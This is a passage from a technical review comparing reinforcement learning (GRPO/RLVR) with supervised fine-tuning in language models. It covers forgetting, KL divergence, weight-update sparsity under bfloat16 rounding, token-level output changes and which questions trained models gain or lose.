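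Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that reinforcement learning does not change the model when it has nothing to learn from a question. When all the responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, that reward produces no update. SFT, however, pushes the model towards the supplied answer on every question, including those it already answers well and those far beyond its ability.

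Both rival papers reject this account, but they interpret it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret it as a claim about negative examples, which REINFORCE doesn't use. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a claim about how GRPO computes advantages, and found that plain REINFORCE also forgot little on MMLU and Countdown. The choice between REINFORCE and GRPO mattered somewhat on IFEval. With Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE gained 17.8 points and lost 7.7 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4.

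These experiments refute a narrow version of the account, in which GRPO's advantages are essential, but they do not rule out a broader one. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also makes no update when every response is wrong. When every response is correct, it does update, but those updates average to zero over the model's own samples. Training on a stored correct response, however, keeps pushing the model towards that particular text no matter how reliably the model already succeeds. The broader version of selective updating depends on fresh samples, so it is compatible with the on-policy explanation and suggests one way that explanation could work.

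Lai and colleagues' tests only partly support their account. When they trained on questions that the starting model had never answered correctly, accuracy rose at first and then fell. When they removed such questions from the seven-task sequence, the average drop from each task's best score grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If these questions had been a main source of interference, removing them should have reduced forgetting, although the filtered runs also used only about half the data.

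Lai and colleagues also gave formatting 10% of the reward's weight, so a group of wrong answers could still receive different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale those small differences up into a full-sized update. Hard questions could therefore have changed the model even when no sampled answer was correct. They describe their explanation as empirically motivated and say they have not proved it.

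### SFT on the nearest correct distribution

If distance from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digit task by drawing labels from what they call an oracle distribution, which is the starting network's own distribution with the wrong digits removed. This is the error-free distribution closest to the starting network's. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning.

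For their ordinary SFT runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used two labellings much further from the starting model than the oracle labels. One labelled every even digit 0, and the other labelled even digits 0 or 4 with equal probability. Odd digits had corresponding labels. Pretraining had used labels drawn uniformly from the five digits of the right parity. If the network had learnt this perfectly, the first labelling would move it ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats in KL(π‖π₀), the second would move it 0.92 nats, and the oracle labels would not move it at all. The experiment therefore shows how badly SFT can do with arbitrary labels, but not how far real training data would move a model.

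The oracle test is good evidence that the choice of target matters more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

The oracle result fits poorly with the theorem in the same paper. If policy gradient ended at the nearest successful policy, it should have approached the oracle distribution and forgotten roughly as little as oracle SFT did. The gap might arise because gradient ascent can drift towards whichever correct answers are already most likely. Sampling noise or unfinished training could also explain it, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

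Self-SFT is the oracle's natural counterpart in a language model, because it trains on the starting model's responses with the wrong ones removed. With enough samples and a good fit, it should end near the successful policy closest to the starting model. But self-SFT on MMLU lowered Llama 1B's scores on other tasks by 34.6 points, more than SFT on another model's responses did. The trained model's KL(π₀‖π) was 39.3 nats, so it hadn't stayed close to the starting model.

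The likely reason is that a few stored responses represent a distribution poorly. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per question and trained on the correct ones for two passes, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models. A model can lower its loss on such data by memorising particular wordings. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the trained task did not reach the same level, even after ten passes.

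### The mode-seeking explanation

Chen and colleagues explain the gap by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), where π* is the tilted reference model, while SFT on samples from π* minimises KL(π*‖π). The first objective is "mode-seeking", because it allows the model to concentrate on one region of the target and ignore others, and the second is "mode-covering", because missing any region incurs a large penalty. On this basis, one might expect SFT to forget less.

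One study simulated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning using bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move, SFT forgot less. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of the overlap with the new behaviour, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. When the model had two curves, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it could move one curve and leave the other in place. Reinforcement learning also began to forget if the new behaviour was far enough away.

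Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove results for a similar two-part model. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour and a the share that it ought to give. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap and the model already represents each correctly, the two losses are

SFT on new data only: −ln(1 − w)

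KL(π‖π*): w · ln(w/a) + (1 − w) · ln((1 − w)/(1 − a))

The SFT loss is lowest at w = 0, where the old behaviour is gone, while the other loss is lowest at w = a, where the model retains exactly the intended share of it.

The difference arises largely because the target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour, while the SFT data contain none of it. If a fraction λ of the SFT examples show old behaviour, the SFT optimum moves to w = λ. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also argues that such comparisons depend on the target distributions as well as the direction of KL.

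The model also doesn't cover training without a KL penalty (β = 0). Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe their objective as KL-regularised reinforcement learning towards a target that explicitly retains old behaviour. Without the penalty, if only the new behaviour earns a reward, the average reward is 1 − w, and maximising it also drives w to zero. So this explanation can't account for the low forgetting in *RL's Razor*, where no run on the language or robot tasks used a KL penalty.

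In a language model, old and new tasks usually come with different prompts, so the model can improve on an arithmetic puzzle without lowering the probability of the right answer to a history question. It forgets because the same weights produce both answers. Treating old and new behaviour as a single distribution leaves out these shared weights.

### Forgetting without the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every setting except Llama models trained on IFEval, and concluded that the penalty is not the main reason the models retain earlier abilities.

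Lai and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the tasks in their training sequence. Average accuracy was 60.0% with β = 0.01 and 59.5% without a penalty. But training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times before it converged, so the 59.5% leaves out the failed attempts.

Abilities outside the sequence changed more. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image, the untrained model scored 86.6% with written working. After GRPO, it scored 88.5% with the penalty and 74.2% without it. On MMLU-Pro, the corresponding scores were 47.5%, 48.3% and 45.2%. When answering directly, the model trained without the penalty improved on both benchmarks, so the damage again appeared when it wrote out its working. These are single runs, but they suggest that the penalty can protect abilities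 that the reward doesn't test, even when it makes little difference to the trained tasks.

### Larger models and better-matched SFT data

*GFT* (2026) repeats the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model trained with SFT had the largest KL divergence from the starting model and forgot the most, while the model trained with GRPO stayed close and kept most of its earlier abilities. Evidence from larger models is less consistent. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, but only with SFT. The larger models started with better general abilities, but lost them at much the same rate as the smaller ones when learning chemistry.

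*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, using SFT responses written by Qwen3-32B. SFT caused much broader forgetting in Gemma than in Qwen, which the paper attributes to Qwen being better matched to a teacher from its own family. On GPQA-Diamond, which was outside the training task, the Qwen SFT model outperformed the reinforcement learning models.

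The main SFT runs in the earlier experiments also used responses from other models, so some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may reflect a poor match between those responses and the student. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) similarly finds that SFT matches reinforcement learning in mathematics when both use the same number of questions. In its simplified theory, SFT generalises to new prompts if the training data include enough examples of the methods those prompts require. This theory concerns generalisation rather than forgetting, but in it, too, the result depends on the data.

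The reinforcement learning runs in these comparisons were also short. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass over the prompts in their language-model runs, and Chen and colleagues made two. Small steps can add up over a long run, so a small gap from π₀ after one or two passes is weak evidence about models trained for thousands of steps.

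## How much the weights of trained models change

For longer runs, anyone can compare the individual weights of published models before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models trained with GRPO, PPO and five other reinforcement learning or preference methods. These methods left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO.

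These figures seem to support the claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model close to its starting point, but they depend on what counts as a change and on how the files store numbers.

### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues object that this misses changes in very small weights. A weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ counts as unchanged, although the storage format has more than a hundred steps between the two values. They instead counted any change in the stored value. By this test, twelve RLVR models had kept 36% to 92% of their weights and three SFT models 0.6% to 18.8%. Some of their results:

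| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO, maths | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, maths | 91.7% |

The two 14B models are the best-matched pair, since they started from the same weights and reached similar scores in mathematics.

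Counts for the same model can differ a lot between papers. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 10⁻⁵ tolerance and found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. The tolerance probably explains only part of the difference. It can hide changes only in weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, because neighbouring 16-bit values above that are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, and only about 6% of weights in the related Qwen2.5-1.5B are that small. The two groups may also have counted different parts of the network.

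The ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning overlap. In Wu and colleagues' survey, SFT left 60% of the weights unchanged in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning left only 47% unchanged in one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why 16-bit storage hides small updates

Most training programs run the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits. Between 0.0078 and 0.0156, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. For a weight stored as 0.01001, the next values below and above are 0.00995 and 0.01007.

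*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) takes 3 × 10⁻⁶ as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. One AdamW step is roughly the same size. A single step moves a weight of 0.010010 to 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010 when stored. The weight needs eleven steps in the same direction to get more than halfway to the next stored value, or about 13 by the paper's rule of thumb. Larger weights need more steps because the gaps between stored values grow with the size of the number.

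Standard training programs keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates can accumulate without being lost. They round this copy to 16 bits each time they run the model, so a 16-bit weight changes only after enough small updates have added up.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO without a KL penalty. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the 16-bit weights in a 30-billion-parameter model stayed the same from one synchronisation to the next. In the GRPO run, however, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred that training never changed about 72% of the weights in one of their runs. It seems more likely that training changed nearly all of them, but most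 by too little to alter their 16-bit values.

Two further tests support this explanation. According to Zhu and colleagues, *RL's Razor* found that most of the sparsity vanished when the weights were stored in 32 bits, although task performance didn't improve. Most of the apparent sparsity also disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

SFT usually uses a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning, which complicates comparisons between them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the rates that work for reinforcement learning are low enough that rounding hides most updates. The surveys of published models didn't hold the learning rate fixed, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the training method. The optimiser also matters. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights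 than AdamW while performing competitively, probably because AdamW enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small.

The KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They attribute these sparse changes mainly to training on responses that the model already finds likely. In support, they found that SFT on a model's own correct responses left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. Small gradients can't fully explain the sparsity, because AdamW rescales them. Gradients that keep changing sign would do more to keep the total change small, because their steps partly cancel.

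### Rounding or a bias in where updates land

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that it doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. They compared five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data, and not all with the same algorithm. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that had changed in both models by the number that had changed in at least one. In one block of the network, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix. It would have been 0.37 to 0.47 if the changed weights in each model had been distributed independently and at random. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns, which stayed in place as training continued.

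Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model biases updates towards certain regions, and they attribute this to the disputed KL bound on each update. To test this, they applied their rotation of the value and output matrices to two attention layers before training, and also reordered the attention heads in one of them. Neither change alters the model's outputs. After training, the overlap with a run from the original weights fell to chance level in those two layers but stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence for the bias.

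Rounding could produce both results on its own. The values a weight can be rounded to are closer together near zero, so small weights change visibly after less movement than large ones. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights would tend to change in each. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how strong this effect could be. In its 8-billion-parameter RLVR model, 27.8% of the analysed weights changed, and 73.5% of those were among the smallest 30%. About 68% of the small weights therefore changed, compared with 11% of the rest. Two runs that changed weights at those rates, but otherwise at random, would have an overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.16 if size made no difference.

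The rotation experiment has the same problem, because rotating a matrix or reordering its heads also changes which positions hold small weights. It shows that the location of visible changes depends on the individual starting weights and not only on what the layer computes, but both explanations predict this. Comparing changes in the 32-bit copies, or only among weights of similar size, would help distinguish the two explanations.

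Gradients provide better evidence of a bias, because they don't depend on whether an update survives rounding. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured the sensitivity of the outputs to each weight θᵢ by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = average over y drawn from π of (∂ log π(y | x)/∂θᵢ)²

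With 0/1 rewards, the expected policy gradient for a weight θᵢ is the average of (r − p) · ∂ log π/∂θᵢ, where r is the reward and p is its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this gradient can't exceed √(p(1 − p)) · √Fᵢ, which is at most ½√Fᵢ, where Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log π/∂θᵢ)². So if changing a weight barely affects the output probabilities, its expected gradient must be small, whichever outputs are rewarded.

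In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues then chose the most sensitive weights before training, froze all the others and trained with Dr. GRPO. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the MATH-500 improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. These results don't establish that the most sensitive weights change most in ordinary training, because AdamW gives weights with small gradients comparatively large steps.

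### Singular values and rotation

Counting changed weights ignores the size and direction of each change. Another approach treats each weight matrix as a whole. Every matrix turns an input vector into an output vector by stretching the input along a set of perpendicular directions and sending the results along another such set. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, which together form its spectrum. A matrix that doubles vectors pointing east and leaves vectors pointing north unchanged has singular values of 2 and 1. Training could change these values, say from 2 to 2.1. It could also rotate the directions, so that the matrix doubles vectors pointing slightly north of east.

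Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely changed the singular values and hardly rotated the directions with the largest singular values, while SFT changed both much more. Shen and colleagues repeated these measurements on Qwen3-8B and added on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a stronger teacher supplies target probabilities for each token.

| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
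|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a representative layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Relative change in singular values | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁵ |

The distillation and RLVR runs started from the same SFT model, used the same mathematics prompts and trained on the model's own responses, yet distillation changed about twice as many weights. On-policy sampling alone therefore doesn't determine how much the weights change. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's more detailed feedback. The SFT column is less comparable because it measures the change from the base model.

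The stable spectrum is weak evidence that RLVR avoids changing singular values, because a small random change to the weights would also leave the spectrum nearly intact. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author as *The Path Not Taken*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates. The change in its singular values was only about 2% as large as the total change in its weights, compared with 32% for the SFT stage before it. A small random change to a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix would move the singular values by about 1/√1,536, or 2.6%, of the size of the total change, because the matrix has 2.4 million entries and only 1,536 singular values.

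Zhu, Cong and colleagues compared how RLVR and SFT change singular values, using a measure that equals 1 for a change with no preferred direction. The averages for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for RLVR and from 89 to 1,364 for SFT. By this measure, SFT changes singular values far more than a random update would, while RLVR shows no strong tendency to protect them.

They also restored the original singular values in the trained model while keeping its new directions. Most of the gains survived, which isn't surprising because this removed so little of the update. Putting the new singular values into the original model didn't give comparable gains. In another experiment, they fixed the singular values from the start and trained only the directions. Qwen3-4B-Base then took 260 updates to reach the accuracy it reached in 400 with ordinary AdamW. RLVR can evidently teach a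 model a lot without changing its spectrum, so a stable spectrum is poor evidence that the model's behaviour has stayed the same. For example, a matrix that doubles north and leaves east unchanged has the same singular values as the one above, but gives a different output for almost every input.

### Merging separately trained models

Wu and colleagues merged pairs of separately trained 7-billion-parameter models, for example by averaging their weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, every method they tried made the merged SFT model better than the average of its two parents and the merged RLVR model worse. One might have expected the RLVR models to merge well if RLVR made small changes in the same places every time.

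They also found that the updates of two RLVR models were nearly orthogonal in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues measured, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds its own fragile shortcut. When two updates of equal size are orthogonal, averaging the models keeps only half of each update, whereas similar updates reinforce each other. This may be a simpler explanation for why the averaged models did poorly. More selective methods worked better, including one by Wu and colleagues and one in *ISO* that combines changes in direction while keeping the original singular values.

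### Short and long runs

The measurements by Zhu and colleagues include five RLVR models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Model | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | maths | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | code | 45.5% |
| ProRL | mixed | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2 | mixed | 36.3% |

The ProRL models, which come from the unusually long runs that reset their reference model, had more changed weights than the other three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length, because ProRL also trained on a broader mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, and its second version used a different algorithm. But the share of changed weights also grew within single runs. Zhu and colleagues saw it grow between steps 240 and 1,200, and Mukherjee and colleagues saw it rise before it began to level off at around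 20%.

The model can keep moving after the number of changed weights levels off, because a weight counts as changed once it crosses to the next stored value, and moving a hundred times as far doesn't add to the count. Rounding also makes the count likely to grow somewhat over time. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 crosses to the next stored value after 31 full-sized steps in one direction, or after roughly 900 steps in random directions. A run of a few hundred steps could therefore leave most weights of this size apparently unchanged, while a run of several thousand would visibly change many of them, even if its steps were no larger.

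### From weights to outputs

A small change in weights can have a large effect on an output if the individual changes push it in the same direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and every weight feeding one of its outputs changes by 0.0001, about 1% of a typical weight. The output rises by 0.41 if the sign of each change matches the sign of its input, but typically moves by only about 0.006 if the signs are random. If this output is the log-odds between two possible next tokens that start out equally likely, the matching changes raise one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, while the random ones typically raise or lower it by only about 0.002.

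The shift in probability from 0.50 to 0.60 corresponds to a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.02 nats, or 10 nats over a response with 500 such choices. If the model runs in 16 bits, weights whose 16-bit values haven't changed contribute nothing to this divergence, but changes to the other weights can be enough to produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing one weight in a thousand was enough for most of the improvement in mathematics.

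Large changes in weights can also leave outputs unchanged, as with the rotated matrices and reordered heads. In less extreme cases, the changes have little effect on outputs for the inputs the model receives. This may partly explain why weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence in the digit experiments.

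## How much the outputs of trained models change

Comparing the starting and trained models' next-token probabilities on the same text measures the change in outputs more directly than counting changed weights. Few published figures of this kind are comparable, because papers use different prompts and different directions of KL divergence, and some average the divergence over tokens while others sum it over a response.

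### Measured KL divergence

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much a model's outputs change under GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems for 140 steps, with β = 0 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They also trained the same model with SFT on solutions that a larger Qwen model wrote in its non-thinking mode. The table gives the KL divergence from the starting model on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and instruction-following prompts (IFEval).

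| Prompts | GRPO, β = 0 | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |

The paper's main text doesn't give a unit or direction for these figures, but their size suggests they are probably averages in nats per token. If so, 0.084 is 84 nats over a 1,000-token solution. The GRPO model had also moved from its starting point on IFEval, although it had trained only on mathematics. The SFT run used a learning rate 50 times as high as the GRPO run's, so the gap between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

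*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports KL from the reference model for looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school problems, KL rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003. Four more runs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, were still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. The paper treats such low values as a warning that a run is unlikely to improve the model. A low KL can therefore mean that training has hardly begun to work, rather than that the model has learned a lot while staying close to the reference.

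None of these figures can be compared directly with the GRPO results of Chen, Razin and colleagues, which measure KL(π₀‖π) in runs with a penalty.

### Which token choices change

Token-level studies are more consistent. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using DAPO without a KL penalty and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO with tighter constraints. At each position in the trained models' answers to AIME problems, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT changed many more positions.

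The main measurement could miss some changes because it kept only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 70% of the probability. Suppose the starting model gives a token 0.72 and the trained model gives it 0.99. Both truncated distributions contain only that token, so the measured divergence is zero, although KL(π‖π₀) at that position is 0.28 nats. Meng and colleagues report that the pattern also holds with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation is probably not the main reason for it.

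Two other counts are similar. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generates text by running the base and trained models on the same prefix. It samples the next token from the base model when their top choices agree and uses the trained model's top choice when they differ. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Huan and colleagues counted the tokens in a response that ranked differently under the starting model. For one word problem, they found 15 such tokens for the GRPO model and 390 for an SFT model.

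These few tokens account for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues generated text with the base model, but replaced its token with one sampled from the trained model wherever the two models diverged strongly. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's text. The table shows the average number of replacements needed to bring one model to about the other's accuracy on AIME 2024.

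| Model writing | Tokens taken from | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The base model's substitutes were mostly reasonable continuations, yet they still led the solution astray.

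A change confined to a small share of the tokens can still be large. If training had raised the chosen token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9 at each of the 280 positions in the third row, each position would contribute about 0.8 nats to KL(π‖π₀), or 222 nats for the whole response. Averaged over all of the roughly 3,600 tokens, that is only 0.06 nats per token.

The new choices are usually tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At strongly divergent positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that almost all promoted tokens were already in the base model's top five, with an average rank of about 2. A response made up of such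 tokens can still be very unlikely under the base model. If the trained model chooses a token with a base probability of 0.2 at ten positions, the base model would make the same ten choices about once in ten million attempts.

In a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Meng and colleagues found that the divergence increased throughout the 200 steps, and increased fastest at the positions that had already changed most.

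### Questions that models keep, gain and lose

In an influential April 2025 study, summarised by Yao and colleagues, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models solved more questions when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' responses had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens high probability on average. A few very unlikely tokens barely change this average. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.01 make a 5,000-token response 92 nats less likely but raise its perplexity by less than 2%.

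Total scores don't show which questions a model has gained or lost. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the results question by question. (This is a separate paper from *Sparsity Curse*, whose first author is also named Wu.) They counted a question as solved if at least one response was correct, and gave both models the same number of attempts, usually between 1,024 and 16,384. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from their counts.

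| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Share of solved questions lost | Share of unsolved questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| ProRL 1.5B, v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% | 3.5% |

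The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions their starting models could solve, but all six lost more questions than they gained. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, tested on mathematics with 256 attempts, could still solve only 88%. It gained 83 questions and lost 104.

ProRL clearly lost more questions than it gained, but the difference is not clear for every model. Phi-4 gained 16 and lost 23, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The starting models had also solved most of the questions, which left few to gain. The four larger models gained a bigger share of the unsolved questions than they lost of the solved ones.

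On leg counting, a puzzle about the total number of legs in a group of animals, the ranking reverses as the number of attempts grows. With one attempt, ProRL answers 28% of the questions and its starting model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL reaches 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL gains little from the extra attempts because it nearly always solves some of the puzzles and almost never solves the rest.

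Some of the starting models' successes after many attempts may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, a model that spreads its guesses widely has an advantage even if its reasoning is no better. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 questions when given 8,192 attempts at each, and ProRL solved 25. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that RLVR often appears to help more when a response must have a valid chain of reasoning as well as the right answer. They also warn against the opposite error of giving the trained model many attempts and the base model few.

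Guessing can't explain all of the changes, because the trained model's probabilities for good reasoning changed too. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. Its log-probability therefore fell by an average of 0.22 nats per token, or 220 nats over 1,000 tokens. On Olympiad questions that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

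Most of these results aren't evidence about β = 0, since ProRL trained with a KL penalty and reference resets. Wu and colleagues provide a closer test by comparing SFT with DAPO, whose standard form has no KL penalty. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset. With 256 attempts per question, DAPO lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while SFT had no net loss on any. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts DAPO scored 55.2% and SFT 66.9%. So SFT can lose fewer solutions than DAPO, even though it usually moves a model further in KL.

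### Why 1,024 failures don't show zero probability

A trained model still gives every correct response some probability, unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. A question counts as lost when the model's chance of solving it has become too small for the test to detect. If that chance is p on each attempt, the probability of failing n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/1,000, a model fails 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time, and with p = 1/10,000 it does so 90% of the time. After 1,024 failures, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%.

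A solution can therefore disappear from the test with very little divergence. Suppose training lowers the success probability on a hard question from 0.3% to 0.03%. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then falls from 95% to 26%, so the question will probably count as lost. The minimum KL(π‖π₀) for this change is 0.002 nats over the whole response, and the minimum KL(π₀‖π), which is more sensitive to lost behaviour, is only 0.004 nats.

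The same arithmetic limits claims about new abilities. A base model that failed a question 1,024 times may still have had a 1/5,000 chance of answering it correctly on each attempt, which training then raised to 1/2. This is a real gain for users, but it doesn't show that the base model was incapable of answering the question.

### Gains and the two-stage account

There is still good evidence that RLVR makes some answers practically reachable for the first time. On three kinds of reasoning puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 nodes, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL kept outperforming its starting model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. Tu and colleagues write that the ProRL project reports solutions that sampling from the base model doesn't reach, with the largest gains on tasks where that model was weak. They also cite gains in theorem proving from an added reward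 for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability.

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile these findings with their two-stage account, in which a better but rarer response eventually catches up. An example with three approaches to a problem, each with its own softmax score, shows how this could happen:

| Approach | Initial probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 60% |
| B | 0.02 | 90% |
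| C | 0.49 | 0% |

At first, training mostly replaces C with A. A's score rises twelve times as fast as B's, and B's probability hardly changes. Once C is rare, the average success rate is close to A's, so B does better than average and A does slightly worse. Probability then moves from A to B. On this account, the model loses solutions early in training and finds new ones if training continues for longer.

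Approach B loses its advantage if training improves the later steps of approach A until A always succeeds. B must also be sampled to be rewarded, and at B's initial probability, a group of eight responses has only a 15% chance of including it.

Wu and colleagues' checkpoints don't follow the order predicted by the two-stage account. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the number of solvable questions first rose, then fell below its starting level. Even ProRL, a very long training run, lost more solvable questions than it gained. The two stages can occur, but these results give little reason to expect them from longer training in general.

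### Loss of variety

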